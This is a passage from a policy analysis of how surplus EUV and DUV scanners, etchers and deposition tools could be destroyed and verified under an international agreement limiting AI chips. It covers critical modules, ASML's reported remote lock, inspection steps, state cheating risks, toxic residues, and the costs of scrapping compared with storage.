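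The forecasts may refer to different milestones. A laboratory could print a few working chips in 2030 and still need years to make a scanner that runs day and night in a fab. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but commercial chips did not follow until 2019. China should need less time because it knows that the method works and has hired people who made it work. The later milestone matters more for estimating breakout time, since a handful of chips from a prototype would not be a significant output.

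### Retired machines and loose parts

When a chipmaker retires a scanner, the industry normally tries to save as much of it as possible. ASML reused 90 per cent of the parts returned from customers and its own factories in 2025, and 88 per cent in 2024, according to its *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*. A tool can therefore disappear from a list of working scanners while its best parts remain in circulation. The mirrors from the 26 retired EUV scanners, for example, may now be spares, parts of other machines, or scrap, and an agreement would need to record which.

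Returning surplus scanners to the manufacturer might still be a good way to dispose of them. It takes the machines out of the owner's control, as UNSCOM did when it removed items from Iraq, and ASML already has the engineers and the serial numbers. The parties would have to forbid ASML to resell the tools, since it usually refurbishes and sells them, and specify where the work takes place. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing* describes plans for a facility inside China, which would be a poor place to keep lenses removed from Chinese scanners. Returning tools to the manufacturer would also not suit etchers or deposition tools made by a company in the same country as their owner.

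Bankruptcies can also put surplus tools back on the market. Reuters' sources said international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found ASML lithography machines listed in Chinese auctions as recently as October 2025. A rule that applied only to chipmakers would not cover a bank that had seized a failed fab's scanners, so the rule should apply to whoever holds the tool.

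A rule on parts cannot easily reach those that were transferred before it took effect. Chinese companies have been collecting lenses, stages and sensors for some time, partly through intermediaries who hide the buyer's identity. Salehi claimed that Iran bought its spare reactor tubes during the negotiations, but buyers of scanner parts have already had years to build up stocks, and no negotiation has begun. A register of critical modules would therefore have to start from the suppliers' records of what they made, and the parties would have to ask what had happened to every recorded lens that nobody could present.

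## How a scanner, an etcher and a deposition tool could be destroyed and checked

Destroying a chipmaking tool starts with deciding which of its parts to ruin. A scanner needs a few modules that only one company makes. Etchers and deposition tools consist largely of parts that many firms sell, so ruining one part achieves much less. No government has published a procedure for destroying any of the three tools. Negotiators would have to work one out from how the machines are built and from what inspectors learned from verifying the destruction of tanks, missiles and fermenters.

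### The modules of an EUV scanner

To print a layer, an EUV scanner fires a laser at falling droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors gather the light and direct it onto the mask. Another set of mirrors, the projection optics, shrinks the reflected pattern and focuses it on the wafer. The wafer and the mask sit on separate stages, which must move in step during exposure. All this happens in a near-vacuum because air absorbs EUV light.

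Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report* puts the number of components at 100,000, and ASML (2025) counts 5,100 suppliers across its whole business. An owner could easily replace most of these parts, but four modules would be harder to replace.

| Module | Who makes it | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | Zeiss, in Germany | Hardest. No other company sells them, and the mirrors take months to make |
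| Light source | ASML, with a laser from the German firm Trumpf | Very hard. Chinese prototypes exist but are much too weak |
| Wafer and mask stages | ASML and its suppliers | Hard, although Chinese firms already build stages for DUV scanners |
| Control software | ASML | Hard to write but easy to copy |

The projection optics are the obvious part of an EUV scanner to destroy. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be under a millimetre high, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*. The team building China's EUV prototype found many other parts second-hand but could not get mirrors like these.

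Breaking every mirror would be safer than scratching them or breaking only one in each set. Each mirror is a block of special glass or ceramic with dozens of very thin reflective layers on its surface. If workers only scratched the layers, a company with the right equipment might be able to strip and recoat the block without repeating the slow work of shaping it. If they broke only one mirror in each set, the owner might be able to assemble a good set from the mirrors left in two damaged ones.

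The light source is the next most useful thing to destroy. Langdao Silex describes its prototype source as 90 per cent Chinese-made, but *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces only 15 watts and that long-term stability is another major problem. Production scanners use several hundred watts. Exposure time is roughly inversely proportional to power, so a scanner with the Chinese source would need well over ten times as long to expose each wafer, which could be acceptable in a laboratory but not in a fab.

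Destroying the software would achieve very little, because the owner could have kept a copy. Inspectors can remove the control computers, but the processors and circuit boards in them are probably easier to replace than anything else in the table.

Ruining the optics is therefore enough to disable an EUV scanner for as long as Zeiss does not supply another set. But a party with other scanners could still use the stages and light source as spares or upgrades, and a party trying to build its own scanner could study them. In either case, inspectors should have these parts destroyed as well. The frame, vacuum vessels and cabinets, which make up much of the machine's 180 tonnes, could go to an ordinary scrapyard.

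DUV scanners would be easier to replace. Workers could ruin all the lenses in a scanner's projection optics, which form a tall column, by drilling down through it. But firms other than Zeiss can make such lenses. Nikon, in Japan, builds immersion scanners with its own optics, and China has begun building immersion scanners too. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five lithography machines a year, against 130 for ASML. At five a year, China would need eight years to replace forty scanners, or two years if it reaches its reported target of about 20 in 2027 and keeps up that rate.

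### Why one module is not enough for etchers and deposition tools

An etcher feeds gas into a vacuum chamber, where a radio-frequency power supply turns it into a plasma that removes the exposed film. A robot moves wafers in and out through an airlock. Many deposition tools have a similar layout, but their gases react to form a film on the wafer, either with the help of a plasma or with heat alone.

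| Module | Who makes it | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber | The toolmakers and contract machine shops | Fairly easy for the metal body, harder for the wafer holder and protective coatings |
| Power supply | Specialists such as Advanced Energy and MKS in the United States, with competitors in Asia and Europe | Moderate. Other industries use similar units |
| Gas delivery | Makers of valves and flow controllers, such as Horiba and Fujikin in Japan | Fairly easy for most parts, which are catalogue items |
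| Wafer handling | The toolmakers and robot makers in several countries | Fairly easy. An engineer could adapt a robot from another tool |

These ratings are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have published replacement times for the modules. They are also less reliable for the newest etchers, which need very precise power supplies and wafer holders that few firms make well. But even a part that is scarce in one country seldom has only one maker worldwide.

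Complete tools are also easier to get. The American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell both etchers and deposition tools. In China, AMEC and Naura make etchers, and Naura and Piotech make deposition tools. According to James, Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition. KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so outselling it in these categories is not hard, but it means that China has a working industry in these tools, which it does not yet have in scanners.

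If inspectors ruined only the chamber of every excess etcher, the owner would order new chamber bodies from a machine shop and fit them with the old power supplies, valves and robots. Iraq did something similar with its casting chambers. The owner would still have to requalify each etcher, which might take longer than the repair.

Inspectors also have to ruin the same part in every tool of a given type. If they ruined the chambers of twenty etchers and the power supplies of another twenty, the owner could combine the undamaged parts into twenty working etchers. Ruining the chambers of all forty would leave the owner with no working etchers until it obtained more chambers. The same applies to scanners, where the choice of module is obvious.

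Etchers and deposition tools are also difficult to count, because many have several chambers around one central robot and a fab can often move a chamber from one frame to another. An owner told to destroy ten etchers could present ten frames with two chambers each, after moving the other chambers to the tools it was keeping. An agreement should therefore count chambers and record how many each frame held on the date of the declaration.

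For etchers and deposition tools, it seems best to destroy the chamber, power supply and gas system together, or to shred the whole tool. Shredding is reasonable because no single part is worth treating separately, and an etcher is far smaller than an EUV scanner.

### What a remote lock leaves intact

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely shut down its EUV scanners at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the scanners, and the Dutch ran simulations of an invasion.

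The sources were anonymous, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment. TNW (2024) adds that the shutdown could reportedly work through the software updates the machines need during maintenance. TNW describes a hidden switch as plausible because ASML's control software has millions of lines of code. Nobody has publicly explained how the lock works, whether it needs a live connection, or how long it would take to undo.

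The optics, light source and stages of a locked scanner still work. The quickest way to reverse the lock is for ASML to send a new command. An owner without ASML's help could try to restore older software, replace the control computers or write new software, all of which would be difficult. Some customers would have a head start. TechCentral notes that TSMC and certain other customers do some of their own routine maintenance under joint service contracts, which give them access to their machines' systems. A state that intended to break the agreement could have engineers work on the problem for years before anyone noticed.

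Bloomberg's sources also said that EUV scanners quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Withholding parts is a slower form of control, but an owner could not get around it by hacking. However, a scanner wears out parts mainly when it runs, so an owner could stockpile spares while its excess machines stood idle and use them after leaving the agreement.

The lock was apparently meant for an invasion and is less suited to a treaty between the United States and China. ASML's records show no EUV scanners in China, so locking them would restrain only other countries. Chinese inspectors would have to trust ASML, a Dutch company whose government has worked with Washington on export controls, not to unlock American machines. China would have to give up DUV scanners, but the 2024 reports describe a remote shut-off only for EUV.

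A lock could still be useful in the first days of an agreement because, if the reports are right, ASML could switch off machines within hours, long before inspectors could visit each fab. ASML would also have some way to notice interference. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) cites an internal ASML document stating that the company automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV fleet. This would presumably help only while the scanner has power and a connection, so inspectors would need seals and cameras once the owner had packed it into crates.

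### Removing modules, ruining them or shredding the tool

The other methods all involve physical work, but they leave different things behind.

| Method | What the owner still has | How the owner could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Software lock | The whole tool | Get the manufacturer to unlock it, or bypass the control software |
| Removal of modules to another country | Everything except the modules | Recover the modules, or fit hidden spares or new ones |
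| Destruction of critical modules | Everything except the modules | Fit hidden spares or new ones |
| Complete shredding | Scrap | Build or buy a new tool |

If the projection optics go abroad, both sides must trust the state that holds them, because it could return them too early or refuse to return them at all. The risk of refusal is real. The only EUV scanner that China's SMIC ever bought has never left the Netherlands because export controls stopped its delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. To Washington, this shows that keeping a tool abroad works, but a Chinese negotiator might reasonably conclude that a US ally would not return equipment it held.

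The optics would also need protection, and sealed containers filled with clean, dry gas would probably be enough. Both parties should be able to check the optics' condition. Otherwise the owner could later accuse the custodian of ruining them, or the custodian could discover that they were already damaged when it received them.

Destroying the optics eliminates the need for a custodian and the cost of guarding them. But an owner with a hidden spare set can restore a scanner just as quickly as if the originals had been sent abroad. Shredding the rest of the machine helps in this case, even though the other parts are easier to make, because hidden optics are of little use without stages, a light source and a frame that fit them.

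Suppose inspectors ruin the optics in a party's forty excess scanners, but the party has secretly kept five spare sets. If the scanner bodies are intact, the party can use the spares to repair five scanners. If inspectors also have the bodies shredded, the party must build five new bodies or take apart scanners it is allowed to use. Shredding the bodies may be unnecessary for EUV scanners, since Zeiss should know how many sets of optics it has made. It is more useful for DUV scanners, whose lenses seem to have been circulating on the second-hand market for years.

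Unlike a software lock, complete shredding is hard to reverse, but it is slow to organise and can destroy the evidence that the right tool was shredded. Inspectors can solve most of these problems by first identifying the critical modules and watching workers break them. The tool would then be useless, and workers could shred the rest in batches.

### An inspection sequence built from the weapons cases

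The following sequence applies procedures from the weapons, chemical and nuclear cases to chipmaking tools. No treaty sets it out, and a real agreement might need something quite different.

1. **Declare.** The party lists every tool by model, serial number, site and owner, including tools in storage, at dealers or in the hands of banks. It also lists the serial numbers of the critical modules inside each tool and of all spares.
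2. **Reconcile.** Inspectors compare the list with the records of the companies that made the tools and modules. Both sides explain any differences before the destruction starts, because an explanation is easier to check while the equipment is still whole.
3. **Confirm identity and completeness.** Inspectors match each tool against the declaration and check that it has every part on a presentation standard like the CFE Treaty's. For a scanner the list would include the projection optics, light source, both stages and control computers. For an etcher it would include all the chambers with their power supplies and gas systems.
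4. **Witness the damage.** Inspectors watch workers break the critical modules. The written procedure should fix what to break and where, and should keep cuts away from assembly joints.
5. **Record it.** Both sides photograph the serial numbers and the broken parts together, sign a statement for each tool and mark its serial number as permanently banned.
6. **Follow the debris.** The wreckage of the critical modules stays under seal until every party that wants to examine it has done so. Inspectors then watch it go to a furnace or landfill.

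In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a similar start for AI chips. States would report where their chips are, inspectors would visit and count them, and cameras would show whether any were removed. They think this could be done immediately if governments grant access, whereas more elegant methods that use security features inside the chips need further development.

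Reconciliation would probably work best for EUV scanners. According to 凤凰网's *担心EUV光刻机流到中国* (2026), a repost on a Chinese news portal, the document ASML circulated in Washington lists the serial number, customer and location of every EUV scanner, working or retired. The source is weak, but the description fits ASML's claim that it tracks each machine.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company had held close to 100 per cent of the Chinese scanner market for almost thirty years, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026). Nikon and Canon have also sold scanners in China, so he may have been rounding up or thinking of particular models. If he was roughly right, ASML's sales records would cover most of the scanners that Chinese fabs bought new. The records would be less complete for used machines, because ASML might know only the original buyer.

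Supplier records would not settle every dispute. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that senior American officials anonymously told Bloomberg they had indications ASML was not acting in good faith over China, but declined to show their evidence. ASML denied the accusation. If the United States doubts the records of a company in an allied country, China can be expected to doubt them too, and the United States would trust records that AMEC or Naura kept for Chinese etchers even less.

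Inspectors should therefore look for records that the manufacturer does not control. According to Silicon Canals, moving an EUV scanner takes about 250 crates and several Boeing 747s, which leaves customs forms, cargo manifests and insurance papers in more than one country. A forger would have to change all of them consistently. A lorry can carry an etcher from a factory to a fab in the same city, so inspectors would have to rely more on the toolmaker's accounts, purchases of chambers and power supplies, and visits to the factory.

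### Swapped modules

An owner could pass the first three steps and still cheat by swapping parts inside the tool. For example, it might replace the good optics in an excess scanner with a worn or damaged set before presenting the scanner for destruction. Every part on the list would be there, and the serial number on the frame would be correct.

This would be hard to spot in scanners with a long history of repairs, such as the DUV machines that Chinese fabs have upgraded with grey-market parts. An honest owner might present a machine whose lens or stage does not match ASML's records, just as Slovakia honestly presented troop carriers without turrets. The parties would need an initial period in which owners could declare past changes without penalty. After that, a mismatch would count as a violation unless the owner had reported the repair.

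An owner could move a serial number from one module to another, so a better check is to measure something that is hard to copy. Each set of projection optics has its own pattern of tiny optical errors, which the manufacturer measures before delivery. Zeiss or ASML could measure a presented set again and compare the results, although wear and later adjustments would change them somewhat. A simpler check is to test whether the scanner still prints to its specification before anyone dismantles it. If it passes and stays under camera surveillance until it is dismantled, it cannot have a bad lens.

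Inspectors could not practically run such tests on every etcher, but they could on every scanner. Suppose a party presents 170 scanners and has replaced the optics in ten with worthless ones. If inspectors test twenty scanners at random, they have about a 28 per cent chance of missing all ten, in which case the party would keep ten good sets of optics. Testing all 170 would remove this risk, to the extent that the test is reliable, and would take less than six months at one scanner a day.

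### Trade secrets

Inspectors from a rival country would learn a lot from watching engineers take a scanner apart. ASML has good reason to worry, since Gore-Langton mentions that an American court ruled in 2018 that a competitor set up by former employees had stolen its secrets. The debris could also be revealing, since a laboratory could measure the layers on a fragment of EUV mirror, and the Shenzhen team learned from dismantling old parts.

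One solution is to let the manufacturer's engineers do the work and keep the rival's inspectors at a distance. The rival's inspectors could read serial numbers, weigh the modules and watch the final destruction through a window, while inspectors from a neutral agency examined the parts more closely. At Votkinsk, American inspectors similarly checked a missile's length and diameter without taking it apart. The rival government would have less evidence of its own and would have to decide whether to trust the agency.

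Afterwards, workers could grind the mirrors to powder but keep the broken mounts, with their serial numbers, so inspectors can check them on later visits. The powder would still have some value to a chemist, so the parties should decide in advance who may take samples.

A tool's computer stores the chipmaker's secret recipes, which are the settings for making each layer of a particular chip, along with logs of what the tool has done. The owner would want to wipe the disks before inspection, but the logs help to show that the tool is the one declared. Inspectors could copy an agreed part of the log, such as serial numbers and repair dates, and then watch the owner destroy the disks. There is some precedent for separating the two kinds of data. ASML services EUV scanners and says it cannot read its customers' proprietary data.

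The work should take place outside the fab. Breaking glass and cutting metal would contaminate the clean room with dust and spoil wafers in the permitted tools, and inspectors would see equipment unrelated to the agreement. An owner could move the excess tools to a separate hall, as long as cameras or seals covered the journey.

### Toxic residues

Etchers and many deposition tools use poisonous, corrosive or flammable gases, and some of the material stays in the chamber, pumps and pipes. Chlorine and fluorine compounds can form acids in moist air, and some residues contain arsenic. Cutting open a chamber before it has been made safe could injure the workers and any inspectors nearby.

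The chip industry already has a standard for cleaning used tools, published by its trade association, SEMI. The *Environmental, Health and Safety Guideline for Manufacturing Equipment Decontamination* (SEMI S12, 2015) applies to tools and parts that may have been in contact with hazardous materials. It covers shutting down, dismantling, labelling and packing a tool for transport, and sets minimum requirements for the paperwork. The party handing over a tool should tell the recipient about any known remaining hazards. SEMI later opened a revision of it, as SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* shows.

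SEMI S12 applies only to equipment intended for further productive use, such as resale, repair or relocation. It would cover modules that go into foreign custody, since the owner might get them back, but not tools sent for shredding. According to the standard, complete chemical cleaning is often impossible without destroying the equipment, so workers would still have to deal with residues after the first cut.

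Working fabs have separate rules for discarded tools. At NY CREATES, which runs a large chip research centre in Albany, New York, the *Policy for Equipment Decontamination* requires equipment for further use to comply with SEMI S12 and equipment for removal to go through another procedure. That procedure, the *Equipment Decommissioning and Removal Procedure*, includes a sign-off checklist and a form certifying decontamination, and refers to SEMI S16, a companion guide on equipment at the end of its life. An inspection agency could adopt forms like these instead of creating its own, and add the tool's serial number and the inspectors' signatures.

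Decontamination gives an owner a chance to cheat, because it comes before destruction and involves taking the tool apart. The owner could remove the best power supply or wafer holder, report that it was contaminated, and claim to have sent it to a hazardous waste plant. Inspectors should confirm that the tool is complete before cleaning begins. Workers could then seal any part they remove in a numbered bag that stays with the tool until the end. If a part is too dangerous to keep, inspectors could follow it to the waste plant.

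EUV scanners are cleaner than etchers because they pattern wafers with light and do not expose them to reactive gases. The main residue is tin from the light source. DUV light sources contain small amounts of fluorine gas, which a technician would have to remove before anyone broke the sources open.

### Ten hidden scanners out of two hundred

The sequence covers only tools that inspectors know about. Suppose a party has 200 scanners, may keep 20 and hides 10. After destroying 170 of the 190 it declared, it still has 30, which is 50% more than the agreement allows.

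In general, the excess as a share of the limit is the number hidden divided by the number permitted.

| Scanners permitted | Scanners hidden | Actual total | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 60 | 20% |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 200% |

A lower limit requires a more accurate count. If the parties can tolerate an excess of 10 per cent and the limit is 20 scanners, inspectors can miss only two of the 200, so they would have to find 99 per cent of them. With a limit of 100, the same tolerance would allow them to miss ten. Negotiators who are unsure of the count might do better to agree on a moderate cut first and a deeper one after a few years of checking.

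Counting hidden machines can understate the excess capacity, because a party would hide its best ones. ASML reports that its NXE:3800E EUV scanner can process 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for an earlier model. If the 20 permitted scanners were the older model and ten hidden ones were the newer, the party could process 5,500 wafers an hour instead of the permitted 3,200, or 72 per cent more, provided it had enough etchers and deposition tools to keep up.

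A party would be more likely to hide DUV scanners than EUV scanners, because it would have to run hidden EUV scanners without ASML's regular service. The party might hide used machines that had passed through several owners, machines that a company had reported as scrapped, or new machines from a domestic factory. Purchases of spare parts and masks could reveal machines that were running, but there would be little sign of machines kept in crates until the party left the agreement.

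People would still know about hidden scanners, because moving and storing ten of them takes drivers, technicians and accountants, and restarting them takes many more people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. But interviews can also mislead, as Iraq's coached witnesses show, especially when the employees live under the government that hid the equipment. Protecting anyone who reports a hidden scanner and resettling them abroad would cost little compared with the machine, since an EUV scanner sells for more than €200 million.

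## What scrapping costs and what it buys

Destroying a surplus EUV scanner costs its owner less than the price of a new one, which is more than €200 million. The owner loses the chance to sell the scanner or use it later, and the other parties gain a longer breakout time. The cost of that extra time depends mostly on how soon the owner could get another scanner.

### What the tools sell for

ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists how many scanners of each type the company sold in the first half of 2026 and the revenue from them. Dividing the revenue by the number sold gives the average price of each type.

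| Type of scanner | Sold, January to June 2026 | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV, the newest type, with the finest image | 3 | €396 million |
| Standard EUV | 29 | €231 million |
| DUV immersion | 40 | €83 million |
| DUV without immersion, 193-nanometre light | 13 | €28 million |
| DUV, 248-nanometre light | 65 | €12 million |
| I-line, 365-nanometre light | 20 | €6 million |

These averages mix different models, and the count includes 17 used scanners. ASML earned €268.7 million from used systems in those six months, or at most about €16 million per scanner. It does not list the used scanners by type, so this figure does not show what a second-hand EUV scanner sells for.

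Makers of etchers and deposition tools do not usually publish unit sales, so the average prices of these tools are harder to calculate. A few million dollars per tool is a reasonable rough figure, and the newest models cost more. A fab needs far more of these tools than scanners, so etchers and deposition tools each still account for somewhat over a fifth of chipmakers' spending on wafer-processing equipment.

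SEMI (2026) puts worldwide sales of wafer fab equipment at $116.9 billion in 2025 and forecasts $143.9 billion for 2026. Lam Research expects 2026 sales in the low $150 billion range, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Lam's investor call.

### Four values for one scanner

Governments and owners could value the same scanner in at least four ways. The figures below assume fifty standard EUV scanners, each bought four years ago at today's average price.

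| Measure | Per scanner | Fifty scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of a new one | €231 million | €11.6 billion |
| Book value, written off over five years | €46 million | €2.3 billion |
| Book value, written off over eight years | €116 million | €5.8 billion |
| Resale value, at 40 per cent of the new price | €93 million | €4.6 billion |
| Lost future output | Depends on what the agreement permits | Depends on what the agreement permits |

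Purchase price matters to an owner who will have to buy a replacement. Book value is the part of the purchase price that the company has not yet charged against its profits. TSMC writes off most of its equipment over about five years and Intel over eight, so a scheme that paid book value would give Intel two and a half times as much as TSMC for an identical four-year-old machine.

Resale value is closer to what the owner loses, but it is the hardest to estimate. The 40 per cent figure comes from Circle Economy's finding that ASML sells its rebuilt older systems for 60 per cent less than the original price. EUV scanners might keep more of their value because they are scarce, or they might be worth very little because an agreement that made fifty of them surplus would leave few permitted buyers.

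Lost output is potentially the largest cost. Lam Research has estimated that every extra $100 billion of data-centre investment requires about $8 billion of fab equipment, according to a transcript published by AlphaStreet. At that ratio, €11.6 billion of equipment would correspond to about €145 billion of data-centre investment. The comparison is crude because the scanners are only one part of a fab and the ratio describes investment rather than profit.

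Most of that loss comes from the limit on production, however, because a surplus scanner would also sit idle in storage. Destroying the scanner reduces output further only if the limit is later raised or removed, so the full value of the forbidden chips should not be counted as a cost of destruction.

### Fifty surplus EUV scanners

The net cost of destroying tools instead of storing them is:

lost resale value − value of salvaged parts + cost of destruction − storage and inspection costs avoided

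Dividing this by the months of breakout time gained gives a price per month. Apart from the average new price and ASML's planned output, the inputs in this example are assumptions:

- Each scanner could be sold for €93 million, 40 per cent of the price of a new one, and would keep that value throughout the agreement.
- Workers destroy the optics, light source and stages. Pumps, cabinets and other ordinary parts from each scanner are worth €4 million.
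- Dismantling, transport, witnesses and waste disposal cost €3 million per scanner.
- Storage would last ten years and cost €1 million per scanner per year, including servicing, guards and inspectors.
- Future costs count the same as present ones.
- A replacement takes as long to install and requalify as a stored scanner, and unsealing takes a negligible time.
- The party needs twenty more scanners to produce a significant number of forbidden chips, and has hidden none.

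Scrapping all fifty scanners forfeits €4.6 billion in resale value. Destruction adds €0.15 billion, while salvaged parts recover €0.2 billion and avoided storage saves €0.5 billion. The net cost is €4.05 billion, or €81 million per scanner.

The months gained depend on how fast the party could buy twenty scanners after leaving the agreement. ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV scanners by 30 per cent, from about 65 in 2026 to roughly 85 in 2027, or seven a month. If the first delivery took six months to arrange and the party then received a fifth of ASML's output, the twenty scanners would take another 14 months to arrive. Destruction would therefore gain about 20 months, at a cost of about €200 million per scanner.

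The result depends most on the resale value. If the scanners lost value in storage and were worth only 10 per cent of the new price, the net cost would fall to about €600 million, or €30 million a month. If they were worth less than about €11 million each, destroying them would cost less than storing them. An owner who expected to use all fifty scanners again might instead count the full €11.6 billion needed to replace them, which would raise the net cost to about €550 million a month.

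Salvage also greatly affects the net cost. If inspectors required only the optics to be destroyed and the remaining parts were worth €30 million per scanner, the net cost would fall to about €2.75 billion. However, the owner could reuse the salvaged stages and light sources, so this cheaper method may gain fewer months.

### When replacements are easy or almost impossible to buy

The same fifty scanners can buy a few months or several years, as the following cases show.

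| Supply of replacements | Net cost | Months gained | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party can buy all of ASML's output | €4.05 billion | 9 | €450 million |
| The party gets a fifth of ASML's output | €4.05 billion | 20 | €200 million |
| The agreement caps ASML's output, and resale values stay the same | €4.05 billion | 60 | €68 million |
| The agreement caps ASML's output, and resale values double | €8.65 billion | 60 | €144 million |

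In the first case, ASML delivers seven scanners a month after the initial six months, so delivering twenty takes nine months in all. The party would also pay about €4.6 billion, which might deter a poor country but probably not a large one.

This case is unlikely at the moment because other customers want the machines too. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that the company expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, and that some customers are already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. Fifty scanners is more than the 48 EUV scanners ASML sold in all of 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. But the shortage comes from the AI boom. An agreement that sharply limited AI chips would reduce demand, so ASML might have idle capacity and no waiting list by the time a party left the agreement.

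An agreement that destroys scanners therefore needs a rule for the factory that makes them. In the last two cases, the agreement caps ASML's output at twelve scanners a year, enough to replace worn-out machines in permitted fabs. If the departing party still received a fifth of that output, it would need more than eight years to get twenty scanners. Building its own might be faster, since the example assumes that would take five years.

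A cap also makes existing scanners scarcer. If owners expected to be able to sell them one day, resale values might rise, as in the last row, and owners would then demand more compensation. Even then, a month of delay costs less than without a cap.

The calculation treats every month as equally valuable, which is probably wrong. The first few months matter a great deal if they give other governments time to negotiate or reimpose export controls. An extra month in the fifth year matters less, partly because the party might have found another way to make AI chips by then.

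Destroying cheaper tools costs little but may achieve little. China's Piotech is building a factory in Shenyang with a planned capacity of 600 deposition tools a year. *关于拓荆科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票审核问询函中有关财务事项的说明* (2025), by the company's auditor 天健, puts the total investment at 1.77 billion yuan, roughly the price of one EUV scanner. The factory takes five years to build, but once it is running, China could replace several hundred scrapped deposition tools in a year. Destroying those tools would achieve much more if the agreement also limited what such factories could make.

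### Who loses most

Destruction is hardest on states that own many tools and cannot make new ones. South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest examples for scanners. South Korean customers accounted for €7.1 billion of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026 and Taiwanese customers for €5.1 billion, together about two-thirds of the total. These figures include servicing and upgrades, but they roughly indicate where the surplus would be under a deep cut. Neither has a company that could replace the machines, so each would depend on ASML and Dutch export licences for replacements.

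The Netherlands is in a much better position. ASML would lose sales while the limit lasted, but it would keep its designs and at least some of its engineers and suppliers. When the limit ended, customers who had destroyed their scanners would have to buy new ones. Replacing the fifty in the example would bring ASML €11.6 billion in orders, more than it would earn by servicing stored machines. Germany would also benefit through Zeiss and Trumpf.

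No US company makes complete advanced lithography scanners, but ASML builds EUV light sources in San Diego, and Lam Research and Applied Materials lead the world in etching and deposition equipment. The US government also has considerable influence over Dutch export policy. The United States could therefore expect to replace destroyed tools sooner than China could.

Destroying equal numbers of machines can set one country back more than another. Suppose the United States and China each destroy fifty comparable scanners, and the United States could buy replacements in nine months while China would need five years to build them. The cuts would add nine months to the United States' breakout time and five years to China's. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for something in return, such as inspectors at ASML's factory or a larger American cut.

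China has no known EUV scanners to destroy, so the problem would arise first with its DUV machines, which it builds only in very small numbers. Zhou and Li (2026), two Chinese securities analysts, estimate that domestic firms supplied 20 per cent of the country's chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from 13 per cent in 2017. In lithography and several other categories, their share was below 25 per cent. Because the domestic share is growing, a ratio that seemed fair at signing might seem generous to China ten years later.

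The toolmakers' governments could reduce the inequality by guaranteeing replacements at a fixed price if the parties ended the agreement together. Owners would then lose less by destroying their tools. The guarantee would have to lapse for any party that left on its own, or it would shorten the breakout time that destruction was meant to lengthen.

### Old machines with civilian uses

One objection to comparisons with nuclear disarmament is that destroying AI chips wastes something of value, since even old ones can do useful work, while warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence do nothing for its economy. The objection also applies to old scanners, many of which make sensors and car electronics.

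Warheads have some civilian value too, because their uranium can be made into reactor fuel. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States over twenty years, earning about $17 billion. The dilution made the uranium useless for weapons but kept most of its civilian value. Few chipmaking tools could be made useless for forbidden chips and still make permitted ones, because both kinds need the same precision.

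The objection is weak for EUV scanners, because nobody would sensibly use a €231 million machine to make simple chips when a €12 million DUV scanner would do. It is much stronger for immersion scanners, which fabs use for a wide range of ordinary products. If the agreement permits those products and there is demand for them, the scanners may not be surplus.

A limit that other governments believe in may be worth the wasted equipment, as Greenblatt argued for AI chips. In the fifty-scanner example, the waste comes to about €4 billion, or roughly 3 per cent of what chipmakers are expected to spend on wafer equipment in 2026. That is a large sum for one company but small for the governments concerned, if they think the forbidden chips could lead to a catastrophe.

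The reply is weaker if storage would be nearly as credible. The additional months alone would then have to justify scrapping, and whether they do depends on who could make replacements. Paying €68 million a month might be reasonable for an EUV scanner under an output cap. For a deposition tool that a domestic factory could replace within weeks, almost any loss of civilian value would be too much.

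### American money for Soviet weapons

The owner bears the loss unless someone else agrees to pay, regardless of who decides the loss is worthwhile. For this reason, Krueger's plan to dismantle the AI chip industry includes a buyout. Governments have paid for disarmament before, but not always for what the owner lost.

In 1991 the US Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. Congress provided roughly $400 million a year for much of the next two decades. By 2012 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines.

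As a condition of the aid, the president had to certify that each recipient was committed to investing substantially in its own disarmament, complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights. The recipient also could not replace the destroyed weapons or reuse their nuclear material in new ones, and it had to help the United States verify the destruction. Most of the aid was equipment and services, much of it from American contractors, which made it harder for officials to divert.

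This approach suited countries that wanted to destroy weapons but could not afford the work. Russia, for example, had blamed a lack of money for its delay in scrapping tanks. The approach would suit chipmakers less well. In the fifty-scanner example, destruction costs €150 million but the lost resale value is thirty times as much, so an offer to pay only for destruction would persuade few owners.

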